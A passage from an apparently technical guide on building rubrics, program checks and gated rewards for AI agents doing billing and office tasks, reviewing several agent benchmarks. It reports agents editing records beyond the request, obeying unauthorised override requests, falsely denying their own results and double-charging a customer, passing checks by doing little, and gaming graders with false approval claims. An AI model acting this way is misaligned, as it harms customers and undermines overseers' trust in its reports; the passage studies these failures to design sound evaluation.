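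The writer should first look for a rule of precedence in the handbook, and if there is none, ask whoever is responsible for the policy. Guessing would train the agent on the writer's preference. Suppose the answer is that approval takes priority over speed, and that on the first day staff must at least request approval and tell the customer. The clauses then produce four criteria:

1. Before the agent posts any part of the $180.00 credit, a team leader or manager in the billing department approves that credit. (Mandatory)
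2. The agent requests approval for the $180.00 credit on the day of the complaint.
3. If a supervisor approves the credit that day, the agent posts it that day.
4. If approval is still pending when the agent stops, its reply to the customer describes the credit as awaiting approval.

The first criterion includes the words "any part of" to apply section 4.3. The fourth overlaps with the existing criterion about pending work, so the writer should merge the two. Programs can check the first three if the billing system records approvals and postings with timestamps.

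### Approval tasks with a reference ruling

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, automated much of this procedure. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. In some tasks, finance, legal and procurement agents rule on requests. These decisions change no business records, so there is no final state to compare.

The rules come from 60 pages of the software company GitLab's published handbook and 11 articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. One language model picked out passages with approval rules and assigned them to departments. Another wrote each rule in a fixed format with conditions, a decision, approvers, the evidence needed and a quotation from the source. The system discarded any rule whose quotation didn't match the source word for word. After filtering, 290 rules remained.

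One extracted rule requires prior approval from an area sales manager or someone more senior when a customer declines GitLab's normal trial and wants a separate evaluation agreement. The quotation supporting the rule is genuine, but the rule doesn't quite match it. GitLab's text tells staff to open a legal request that includes a request for the manager's approval, along with details such as the length of the evaluation. The rule leaves out the details and requires proof of the approval itself. An exact quotation guards against invented rules, but someone still has to compare the rule's meaning with the text.

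The system creates a task by choosing rules and building a case that triggers them. In one example, a contractor returns to GitLab exactly 90 days after their last contract ended, and a background-check rule covers gaps of up to 90 days. The system adds rules that nearly apply, such as one for a different type of worker. It can also remove a necessary fact or a supporting document. A program then applies the rules to the case and produces a reference ruling for each department.

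The grading compares three parts of each agent's answer with this ruling: the decision, the rules cited in support, and any flags for missing information. Checking the citations can reveal that an agent reached the right decision for the wrong reason, and checking the flags can reveal that it filled a gap with an assumption and guessed correctly.

The best model succeeded on 80% of the 80 single-step approval tasks, but no model succeeded on more than 8 (40%) of the 20 multi-step tasks. The program's rulings are deterministic, but three language models decide by majority vote whether an agent's work matches the reference, so the abstract's description of the grading as deterministic is only partly accurate. Some interpretation is hard to avoid because the approval agents explain their reasons in free text. They are also instructed to answer "out of scope" where the reference ruling uses "not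 applicable", so a literal comparison of the labels would reject a correct answer.

### Errors in rules that models extract

Yu, Kim and Choi measured how often extracted rules were unusable. They had a language model extract rules five times from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, which gave 79 airline candidates and 53 retail candidates. 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules named real tools but could not work as written. For example, the retail policy requires agents to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. A confirmation rule from the airline policy would have required the customer's permission just to check a flight's status.

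NOMOS catches these errors by comparing each rule with the list of available tools and their inputs. That comparison can't reveal a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. For example, a telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. The researchers found this mistake by replaying the rule over recorded rollouts that had passed the benchmark, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A rubric writer can similarly test a new criterion on work that experts have already accepted. If nearly all of it fails, the criterion is probably wrong.

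Anand and colleagues look for errors by having GPT-5.4 interpret the same passage twice. It writes the checks for a task and, separately, a formal description of the procedure, including what each tool requires and changes. A solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a set of logical conditions, then compares the two. If it finds a sequence of tool calls that passes the checks but breaks the described procedure, the checks may be too weak. If a sequence follows the procedure but fails a check, that check may be too strict. A language model proposes repairs, and people can review whatever remains unresolved.

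Of the 703 test cases the system generated, 285 (41%) were included in the benchmark. The share ranged from 26% for a long cabin-safety manual to 71% for the airline policy in τ²-bench. Anand and colleagues inspected the automatically validated cases and found none in which the checks and the description shared the same error. However, the solver can detect only disagreement between the two, so it would miss the error if GPT-5.4 misread a clause the same way both times.

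In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes checking code and a proof that the code matches a formal specification. People still have to confirm that the specification matches the policy and contains no conflicting rules.

### Clauses that call for discretion

Some clauses cannot be tested exactly. *interwhen* contrasts fixed rules with soft ones such as "respond as soon as possible" and with general guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which translates policies into machine-readable rules, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

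Suppose another section of the billing handbook requires "a reasonable effort" to reach the customer before closing a complaint. A writer could turn this into "the agent sends at least two messages", but that would invent a policy, and training would teach the agent to send two messages whether or not they helped. It is better to ask supervisors for past cases in which the effort was clearly enough or clearly too little, then write a criterion for the facts of this task. If Harbour Dental's account lists two email addresses and the first one bounces, the criterion could be:

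> After the message to the first address bounces, the agent writes to the second address before closing the complaint.

This rules out an obvious failure without defining reasonable effort for every complaint. If two experienced supervisors disagree about whether an agent did enough, the rubric shouldn't penalise either choice.

### Steps whose order matters

The numbered steps in a procedure don't always have to happen in order. It probably makes no difference whether the agent moves the complaint to the right queue before or after writing to Dana. The writer can ask whether swapping two steps would cause a problem, and require an order only if it would.

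Where order matters, a loosely written check can miss a violation. In a hardware-procurement example from Anand and colleagues, an agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker to fetch an item. With tᵢ for the tool call at position i, their formula requires that:

for some i < j, tᵢ = check_inventory and tⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker

An agent that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and then assigns a picker again satisfies this formula, although its first assignment broke the rule. For approvals, the condition should cover every posting and tie each one to its own approval. If eᵢ is the event at position i in the log and c is a credit that needs approval, then:

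for every j where eⱼ = post(c), there is some i < j where eᵢ = approve(c)

An ordering check can also fail because a step never happened. Across the six models that Anand and colleagues tested, agents failed 10,895 checks. In 76% of these failures, the agent left out either a required call or a call that an ordering check depended on. Grading whether a step happened separately from when it happened makes it easier to see what the agent got wrong.

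### Superseded versions

If the company raises the approval limit to $200 on 1 October, a $180.00 credit posted that day no longer needs approval. A rubric based on the September handbook would fail an agent for following the current policy. If the writer records the handbook section and version beside each criterion, they can find every criterion that a change affects. *HANDBOOK.md* changes the rules for every task, which makes version errors visible. A lab result might be valid for six months in one version and twelve in another, so an agent that relies on a remembered policy will fail.

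Companies also change policies without issuing a new handbook. One task in *HANDBOOK.md* asks an agent to schedule exit interviews at a university under a 41-page procedure that its author has amended by email. The request makes those amendments authoritative, so an agent that follows only the original document gets the schedule wrong. In other tasks, someone with no authority to override the policy makes a plausible request, and Panavas and colleagues found that agents often obeyed. The clause record should therefore state who may amend the rule, because a judge that sees only a later email can't tell a valid amendment from an unauthorised request.

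### Rules that nobody wrote down

Written procedures assume a lot of knowledge. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a real clinic procedure that requires staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it appears twice. Experienced staff may find both obvious. The expense-approval rule also omits where an agent can find the manager's ID and which system to use.

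Interviews can reveal some unwritten rules, and comparing finished cases with the handbook can reveal others. For example, supervisors might return every credit request that lacks a ticket number, even though the handbook doesn't mention this requirement. Before adding such a rule to the rubric, the writer should make sure the agent can discover it, perhaps from a note in the files or by asking a simulated colleague.

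Actual practice sometimes contradicts the written policy. For example, supervisors may routinely approve credits after staff have posted them, even though the policy requires approval first. Grading by actual practice would train an agent to break the policy, so the rubric should follow the written policy until the person responsible changes it.

### One policy rubric or a rubric for each task

The approval clause applies to every large credit, so a company could write one rubric for its whole billing policy and use it on every complaint. That takes less work and keeps the rules in one place, but any flaw in the wording affects every task.

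Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, examine such reusable rubrics as measuring instruments. Their reasoning is that the same judge with a different rubric measures something different. If a rubric asks only for replies that are helpful, factual and clear, a judge may give high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. They audit a rubric in four ways:

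- **Structure.** Each criterion should test one observable behaviour and have a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** Scores should stay similar across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion.
- **Preference fit.** The rubric should help a judge predict which of two responses people preferred.
- **Robustness.** An attacking model writes responses meant to score well while violating a criterion's purpose. The measure is the share of attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations.

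Roy and colleagues tested rubrics derived from human preferences rather than policy documents. For each of 1,000 pairs of responses, a model lists the differences between the preferred response and the rejected one. The system then merges thousands of these differences into about 20 reusable criteria. The researchers compared these criteria with rubrics from five other methods, using four sets of preference data.

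No method did best on every measure. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to robustness, evidently because judges can agree on a verdict when they all miss the same problem. One method's rubrics scored 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, yet 52% of attacks on them succeeded. Another method's rubrics scored only 0.32, but 30% of attacks succeeded.

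Roy and colleagues also tried two repairs on their own rubrics. First, they kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, which raised the accuracy of preference predictions from 65.0% to 68.6%. Second, they rewrote criteria that attackers had exploited, for example by stating when a criterion applies or what it must not reward. Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Rewriting without regard to agreement reduced successful attacks further, to 29.9%, but lowered agreement to 0.488. The attack rates are approximate, because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model flagged.

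The audit and the rewriting methods could be useful for a billing policy, but learning the criteria from preferences would be risky because a customer may well prefer a reply that promises an immediate credit to one that explains the approval process. Roy and colleagues exclude hard policy constraints from the method's scope because such rules should override preferences.

A rubric written for one task can be more specific. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether this helps language-model judges prefer a physician's answer to a bad one on health questions from HealthBench. The judges had either no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared across many questions, or criteria written for the question at hand. They did best with the question-specific criteria. With the general ones, the two answers often tied because both satisfied the criteria. The test somewhat favoured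 specific rubrics, however, because the bad answers came from a model that had to follow rubrics for unrelated questions, so they were likely to miss the details that a question-specific rubric checks.

Dhole and Agichtein also used retrieval to try to improve model-written rubrics. Their system retrieves rubrics for similar questions, not medical guidelines or other documents, although the paper's title refers to "domain knowledge retrieval". With these examples, a model wrote rubrics that were closer to expert rubrics and better at separating good answers from bad ones. This supports giving a model finished rubrics from similar billing complaints. It is only indirect evidence that giving it the relevant handbook sections would work, and the study's questions involved neither company records nor tools.

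For office work, the company can keep one shared set of clause records and build each task's rubric from it. The record for section 4.2 stays the same across complaints, while the criterion for this one names the $180.00 credit and the people who may approve it. Task rubrics also leave the judge less to decide. In PReMISE's rubrics, only about 58% of the criteria applied to a typical prompt, so a judge using the whole rubric must first work out which ones are relevant. The writer of a task rubric can settle most of that in advance, so the judge has to decide whether a criterion applies only when that depends on events in the rollout, such as whether the supervisor replied that day.

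## What programs can still check in a partly checkable task

A program can check the records to see whether a supervisor replied that day, so the judge doesn't have to. Programs can settle many requirements like this, but their reliability depends on what they compare. A check that accepts only one exact result fails some good work, and a check on a single field can pass an agent that damaged the field next to it.

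### Comparing everything with one reference copy

The strictest check compares the whole final database with a reference copy. τ-bench does this with a hash, a short code computed from all the stored values, so a change to any value changes the code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which a successful rollout scored 1.0 and the same rollout with one corrupted database write scored 0. This comparison catches wrong amounts, missing changes and stray edits anywhere in the database.

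Comparing database hashes also fails good results that the designers didn't anticipate, such as a card refund where the reference copy contains a credit. Nearly every agent that adds a note to the complaint fails too, because its wording won't match the reference. Because a hash doesn't show where two databases differ, Thinkingbox lists the fields that don't match, as Li and colleagues explain. This helps designers find out whether the agent or the reference is wrong.

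Sometimes the expected answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a user cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly reported $402 + $306 = $708. It failed because the task required the reply to contain "1628". In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed on all five attempts at a task.

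The idle agent that passes τ²-bench's refusal tasks also passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Tasks that an idle agent can pass need a second check, such as a required lookup or a criterion about the reply.

### Checking only the fields that matter

A program can instead test a few named fields, for example that the complaint is in the billing queue and has high priority. The wording of a note no longer matters, so fewer good solutions fail. The test can require an exact value, or only that a field isn't empty or that a list has a minimum number of entries. A good solution fails only if the designers check for a field or value that the task didn't require, such as a credit when a refund would also be acceptable.

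A program that checks only the fields named in the goal misses damage to any other field. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 damaging rollouts by three models on one task about a change request. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's status alone but edited something else, such as its description, closing notes or implementation plan. The environment's own checker tested only the fields the goal named, so it scored all 18 as successes.

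### Comparing the records before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) combines loose requirements with full coverage. Its benchmark has 224 tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program copies every table before the agent starts and again after the agent stops, then lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and an expected count. In the billing task, one assertion might be "one new credit of $180.00 on Harbour Dental's account", which fails if the agent posts two.

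The program then looks for changes that no assertion explains. If D is the set of changes, E the changes that the assertions explain and I the changes to ignored fields, such as the time of the last update, the rollout is clean only if:

D ⊆ E ∪ I

Any other change sets the task's score to zero. Pysklo and colleagues call this a closed-world rule. It protects every record by default, so the designers don't have to guess what an agent might damage. τ-bench also detects unrelated changes, because it hashes the whole database, although *Agent-Diff* says it doesn't. The advantage of *Agent-Diff*'s method is that an assertion can require exactly one new note without specifying its wording.

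The comparison covers only what the program copies. The scoring in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also covers user permissions, settings and rules on how long to keep data. Before the experiment, the researchers injected known damage into each type of database to confirm that the comparison detected it. Even a complete comparison misses a change the agent makes and later reverses, such as a credit posted in the morning and deleted in the afternoon.

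### Which extra changes count as damage

A closed-world rule can fail an agent for something harmless, so designers have to decide which extra changes to forgive. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It defines collateral damage as changes that the agent makes without the user's authority while carrying out an innocent request:

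collateral damage = changes made \ (authorised changes ∪ routine bookkeeping)

The backslash means "except for". The only routine bookkeeping SABENCH allows is marking an email as read when the agent also deals with it.

One task asks the agent to reply to a client's urgent complaint about an API timeout. Four of the 11 models sent the reply but also commented on a linked support ticket. SABENCH counts the comment as damage, though many support managers would welcome it. In a separate audit, three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's labels. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so the boundary of what counts as damage is uncertain for about a quarter of the sample.

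The choice of boundary also affects the rate of collateral damage, which was 15.2% of all runs, or 7.6% if only changes visible outside the company count. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, where any change before asking a question counts as damage. Without the ambiguous requests, it was 4.1% (60 of 1,477 runs), which is a better estimate of how often an agent does a clear job and then something extra.

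Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they caused damage. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. An agent can avoid damage by asking needless questions, so the benchmark measures those too. Gemini 3.1 Pro caused damage least often (5.5%) but asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

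### Checking the action log

Some policy violations don't show in the final state. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of τ²-bench's airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated policy even though the final state was correct. A program can look for such violations by checking the log for required calls, forbidden calls and calls made in the wrong order.

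Im tried about the simplest log check possible, which only compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 cases in which human annotators had confirmed a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when policy required a refusal. A language-model judge passed 10 or 11 of these cases, depending on the material it had. However, the check needs a label for whether each task calls for a change. If a task does call for one, the check passes any change, including the cancellation of the wrong reservation.

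More precise checks look at the arguments of a call, the values that the agent enters. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses functions that test, for example, whether an address contains a valid US state. In one CRM-Agent-Bench task, a customer with $180 in an account asks to transfer $1,000, learns that the funds are insufficient, and changes the amount to $50. The agent may validate the $1,000 transfer, which is how it discovers the problem, but must not execute it. A check that banned every call containing $1,000 would therefore fail an agent that acted correctly.

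Log checks are more likely than state checks to reject good work, because they restrict how the agent gets to the result. Sharma and colleagues found 11 instances in which an agent worked out a sum in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. In one, it correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. The agent broke a rule, but the customer got the right figure. Log checks are worth that risk only when the steps themselves matter, as they do for approvals.

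### How CRM-Agent-Bench combines its checks

CRM-Agent-Bench uses both state and log checks. Its 555 tasks cover nine business areas, including retail, payments and travel. Each task lists only the checks that apply to it. Banerjee and colleagues group the checks into six families, and most tasks use several.

| Family | What must be true | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions | The agent successfully makes the required calls | 529 |
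| Arguments | Those calls contain the right values | 493 |
| Order | Certain calls follow a set order, with other calls allowed in between | 164 |
| Response content | The agent's messages meet written criteria | 402 |
| Target state | Named fields have the right final values | 180 |
| Forbidden actions, arguments or state | The agent makes no forbidden call and leaves protected fields alone | 165 |

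Each check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A task with n declared checks has the result:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A single failure makes Y zero, so a persuasive reply can't compensate for a missing payment.

A judge, GPT-5 mini, grades only the response content. It receives the user's instruction, the criteria and the agent's visible messages, but not the tool calls, their results or the final state. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, an explanation and an exact quotation as evidence. It also reports whether the messages contain a contradiction. A program checks that each quotation appears in the conversation. The reply passes only if it meets every criterion and the judge reports no contradiction.

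Programs check the records to see whether a payment went through, so an agent can't get credit for a payment by persuading the judge that it happened. But the judge can't compare the agent's explanation with what the agent did, only with facts that the designers wrote into the criteria, such as how many loyalty points the customer should have earned.

### A checkout that ran twice

The checkout that left a customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155 shows how the checks work together. The task required four calls in order: take the payment, send a receipt, award the points and log the transaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all four successfully and told the simulated customer about the 155 points.

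The customer then asked for timestamps and identifiers that the tools hadn't supplied. Under this pressure, the agent falsely claimed that it had made up its earlier result. It later reran the entire checkout, which created a second payment and doubled the points.

The checks on actions, arguments and order passed because the log contained the required calls with the right values, in the right order. The repeated calls did not count against the agent. The judge found the correct statement about 155 points and reported no contradiction, even though the agent had denied its own result in a visible message. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this was the judge's mistake.

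That check caught the second payment indirectly, through the points it earned. If the designers hadn't declared the loyalty balance, the agent could have charged the customer twice and passed. A limit of one payment call or a closed-world comparison of the payment records would have caught the fault directly. SABENCH's definition of collateral damage could miss a repeat like this because it compares sets of changes, and adding an identical item doesn't alter a set.

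### Results and limits of the benchmark

Strict success rates across the sixteen systems ranged from 64.32%, for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, to 83.60%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The top eight systems were within 2.88 percentage points of one another, so their exact order means little. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two later rounds, but 30 tasks had different outcomes between the two.

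Grading only the response overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 points for four systems. Some of that overstatement comes from counting the 153 tasks with no response criterion as passes, rather than from misleading replies.

Missing or incorrect actions were the largest category of failure for every system, partly because each failed task is counted in only one category and actions are checked first. A larger concern is that 529 tasks require particular calls while only 200 check any part of the final state, so the benchmark relies heavily on the kind of check most likely to reject a good alternative. The designers ran a reference solution to confirm that each task was achievable, but this doesn't show that other good solutions pass. Validation by people and domain experts is still to come, so the share of failures that were acceptable work is unknown.

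The sixteen systems each attempted the 165 tasks with explicit policy constraints, for a total of 2,640 trials. The agent passed all the negative checks (those for forbidden actions, arguments or state) in 91.2% of trials, but met the full contract in only 66.8%. Most failures came from incomplete or incorrect work rather than forbidden acts. As with conditional criteria, an agent can pass negative checks by doing very little. Nemotron Super 3 120B passed them most often (95.2%), but it ranked 14th overall and made the fewest tool calls per task.

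Only 45 tasks declare any protected state to guard against collateral damage, and they protect 49 fields in total. In the other tasks, an agent could alter an unrelated record and still pass unless another check happened to cover it.

### Dividing the billing complaint between program and judge

A program should check a requirement if the software records the relevant facts in a structured form and the designers can write a condition that accepts every good outcome. The judge should assess a requirement if the verdict depends on what someone's words mean. Many requirements involve both, and the designers should split them so that the judge never decides something that can be determined from the records.

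Applied to Harbour Dental's complaint, the rule gives this division:

| Requirement | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Route the complaint | Queue and priority are right | – |
| Get approval | The agent requests it that day, and approval comes before any posting | Only if approval is in free text: does the message approve this credit? |
| Return the money | Credits and refunds total $180.00 if a supervisor approves that day, otherwise $0 | – |
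| Explain the bill | – | The reply attributes $180.00 to a duplicate charge and $56.40 to usage that is still payable |
| Inform Dana | Exactly one summary reaches her | The summary is accurate and has a usable layout |
| Report pending work | Has the credit posted when the agent stops? | The messages describe that status correctly |
| Protect other customers | Their records are unchanged | The messages disclose nothing about them |
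| Leave the rest alone | Nothing else changes, including the renewal date | – |

The condition on the money tests a total so that it accepts a $180.00 credit, a refund of that amount, or a credit that the agent reverses before issuing the refund. It fails an agent that posts the credit twice, because the total is then $360.00. Two credits of $90.00 satisfy the condition, but the approval check fails an agent that split the amount to avoid asking a supervisor.

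The last row is a closed-world rule, so the designers have to list its exceptions. Timestamps and read markers can change. The agent may also add a note to the complaint, because that is a normal part of updating the account. A note on another customer's complaint would fail the check, even if its wording were helpful.

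## Combining executable checks and judged criteria into one reward

Once the program and the judge have graded their parts of the billing complaint, the verifier must combine their verdicts into one number for training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates weighting, which sets how much each criterion contributes, from aggregation, which sets how the scores combine. For example, giving approval a weight of 3 makes it matter more than layout, but doesn't determine whether good work elsewhere can make up for a missing approval.

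### Two rollouts under five rules

The first form of the billing rubric has four executable checks and five criteria worth 10 points. Rollout A passes all four checks and gets approval for the credit, but it tells Harbour Dental that the whole $236.40 was a duplicate charge, so it fails the explanation criterion (weight 2). Rollout B explains the bill correctly but posts the $180.00 credit without asking a supervisor, so it fails the mandatory criterion (weight 3). It also gives the complaint the wrong priority and therefore passes only three of the four checks.

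Each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With n checks (verdicts d₁ to dₙ) and k criteria (verdicts c₁ to cₖ, weights w₁ to wₖ), the rules use four quantities:

- P = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n, the share of checks passed;
- U = (c₁ + … + cₖ) / k, the share of criteria met;
- W = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ), the weighted share of criteria met;
- G = 1 if the rollout meets every mandatory requirement, and 0 otherwise.

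| Rule | Reward | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | d₁ × … × dₙ × c₁ × … × cₖ | 0 | 0 |
| Unweighted fraction of criteria | U | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted fraction of criteria | W | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average of checks and criteria | (P + W) / 2 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Gated average | G × (P + W) / 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The gate G can multiply any of the other scores. Multiplying the weighted fraction by G, for example, would give 0.8 for A and 0 for B. Most billing managers would rate A far above B, because A's wrong explanation takes one more email to fix, while B's unapproved credit is a breach of financial control. Two of the five rules give both rollouts the same score.

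### All or nothing

Conjunction, the rule in CRM-Agent-Bench, gives a reward only when every component passes. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues apply it to two components, multiplying a verdict on the database by a verdict on whether the agent's replies contain the required information. Its successor, τ²-bench, has five possible components, which are listed in *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents: the database, the information in the replies, the required calls, the state of the user's device, and statements in ordinary language about what the agent did. Each task selects some of these, and the reward is their product.

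A reward formula can include a judged component even when some tasks have no criteria to judge. In the March 2026 release of τ²-bench, 112 retail tasks combine a database check with judged statements, but *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that only 40 of them contain any statements. For the other 72, the reward effectively depends on the database check alone.

Under conjunction, a trial passes only if it meets every criterion. Panavas and colleagues grade their handbook tasks this way, arguing that a workflow that violates one business control has failed, however many others it satisfies. When they allow a trial to miss one criterion and still pass, the pass rate for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting rises from 21.9% to about 46%, and the rate for GPT-5.5 rises from 21.5% to about 32%. The two models look nearly equal under the strict rule, although Claude Opus 4.8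 fails by only one criterion far more often.

However, the missed criterion was often an approval, a hold or a limit on the scope of the work, so forgiving any one failure would excuse rollout B's kind of mistake as well as rollout A's.

If the reward requires every check and criterion to pass, hard tasks may produce no successes in training. When every rollout in a GRPO group scores zero, the update has nothing to reinforce, even if one agent handled the whole complaint except for one figure and another did nothing. Even so, *AdvancedIF* (2025) got better results from an all-or-nothing reward than from a fractional one.

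Developers can also train on one scoring rule and report another. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes Surge's simulated company, Mehta and colleagues used the unweighted fraction of criteria met as the training reward, but counted a task as passed only if it met every criterion. The fraction distinguishes between imperfect attempts, and buyers can use the stricter pass rate to see how often the whole job was right.

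### Easy points and hard ones

Under the unweighted fraction, an agent loses as much for a clumsy layout as for an unapproved credit. Both rollouts miss one criterion in five, so both score 0.8. The fraction also leaves out B's wrong priority, because only the checks cover that.

Weighting the criteria lowers B's score only to 0.7, because points from the other criteria still make up for the missing approval. Gunjal and colleagues saw minimal differences in performance when they included weights in training.

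*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted sum of criteria changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

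The same paper groups related criteria so that a group earns its combined weight only if all its members pass:

R = (W₁s₁ + … + Wₘsₘ) / (W₁ + … + Wₘ)

Here sⱼ is the product of the verdicts in group j, and Wⱼ is the sum of their weights. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, naming an item lost 0.3 points instead of gaining 7.3. In training, grouping recovered about a third of the quality that the weighted sum had lost, while changing the weights recovered none. *Harness-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to executable checks. In one task, the agent collects documents from six people, updates a register and reminds anyone whose documents are missing. A module's weight counts toward the score only if all the module's checks pass.

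Grouping has to follow the structure of the work. Suppose the billing task's designers grouped the three criteria about messages: the explanation, the disclosure of other customers' data and the description of pending work. Rollout A would then lose 6 points instead of 2 for its one wrong explanation, and its score would fall to 0.4. Rollout B would still score 0.7, so the agent that skipped approval would rank above the one that misread a bill.

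### Prices that nobody chose

Averaging the checks and criteria makes B's wrong priority affect the score, but it also sets relative penalties that the designers may not have considered. The four checks share half the reward, so each is worth 0.125, while a criterion of weight 2 is worth 0.1. Giving the complaint the wrong priority therefore lowers the reward more than disclosing another customer's invoice does.

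The reward lost for failing a check also depends on how many checks the designers happen to write. With eight checks instead of four, each would be worth 0.0625, although the priority of the complaint would matter just as much as before. Designers can catch this by calculating how much reward each failure would lose on its own and asking someone who knows the business whether the resulting ranking of failures makes sense.

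Software makes it easy to adopt a rule without this step. *Judge criteria*, from the agent-task packaging framework Harbor, lists the ways Harbor's grading tool can combine a judge's verdicts. These include taking a weighted mean, requiring all criteria to pass, and requiring certain criteria to pass. By default, Harbor averages all the program checks in a folder, then averages the result with any judges in the same folder, giving the group of checks a weight of 1.0. Designers can change the group's weight or turn the group into a gate, but they may not realize they should.

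### Gates and linked checks

A gate suits requirements that good work elsewhere cannot offset. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving rubrics during training, multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each hard constraint.

The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose A and B are in a GRPO group with two poor rollouts that respect the approval rule and score 0.4 each. Under the ungated average, the group's mean is about 0.61 and B scores 0.725, so the update makes B's steps more probable, including the unapproved posting. With the gate, the mean is 0.425 and B scores 0, so the update makes those steps less probable.

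*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses the same problem in search agents by adding rubric points only to rollouts whose final answer is correct. When it added them to all rollouts, incorrect ones could score above their group's average, especially early in training, when few rollouts were correct.

A gate needs a clear threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses judges that can give partial marks, so it sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but below 1. This allows one essential criterion to be slightly incomplete. That allowance would be wrong for a criterion that checks whether a supervisor approved the credit, since the supervisor either approved it or didn't.

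A gate also magnifies judging errors. If a call to the judge times out, Harbor records the affected criteria as 0 and logs a warning. This takes a few points off the reward when the criterion is ordinary, but a mandatory criterion reduces the whole reward to zero even if the agent did nothing wrong. Designers should therefore rerun such cases before using the score.

The opposite error is a judge that passes a mandatory criterion when it shouldn't. Suppose B's agent writes "a supervisor has approved this credit" and the judge believes it. B's weighted fraction rises to 1, the gate stays open and the gated average comes to 0.875. Designers can prevent this by linking the criterion to the timestamp check on approvals. If check j is linked to criterion i, the verdict becomes:

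cᵢ × dⱼ

A failed check now makes the criterion fail, whatever the judge decided, so B's reward returns to 0. If the check passes, the judge can still fail the criterion if the approval was for a different credit.

Links can also stop an agent from earning points for work that depends on something it never did. For example, if no summary reached Dana, the agent shouldn't get a point for the summary's layout. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) handles such dependencies with a graph of the criteria and adjusts each criterion's score to account for related criteria. For an office task with a few obvious dependencies, direct links are simpler.

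A faulty check can overrule a judge who was right. If the timestamp check looks only for approvals made through the billing system, it will fail an agent whose supervisor approved the credit by chat. A check should be able to overrule the judge only if it accepts every legitimate way of meeting the requirement.

For the billing complaint, a gated average with a linked approval check seems the best of these options. The designers should still keep every individual verdict, because a reward of 0 doesn't show whether the agent skipped approval after otherwise careful work or failed at everything.

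### Bank-World: gated rewards on 50 banking tasks

The benchmark *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) uses both gates and links. It gives agents 50 tasks in two simulated banks, such as paying off loans, reconciling returned payments and dividing assets. In 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment and works alone. In the other 25, it assists a simulated manager who supplies information, approves requests and sometimes changes his instructions.

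The single-turn reward is a gated weighted fraction:

r = G × W

Here, a failed check affects the score through the criteria it is linked to. Unlinked checks only provide evidence. Every task has two mandatory criteria, one for the main decision and one for the required actions, which together carry 50% to 60% of the weight. An attempt scores 0 if it fails either one and at least 0.5 if it meets both, so no score falls in between.

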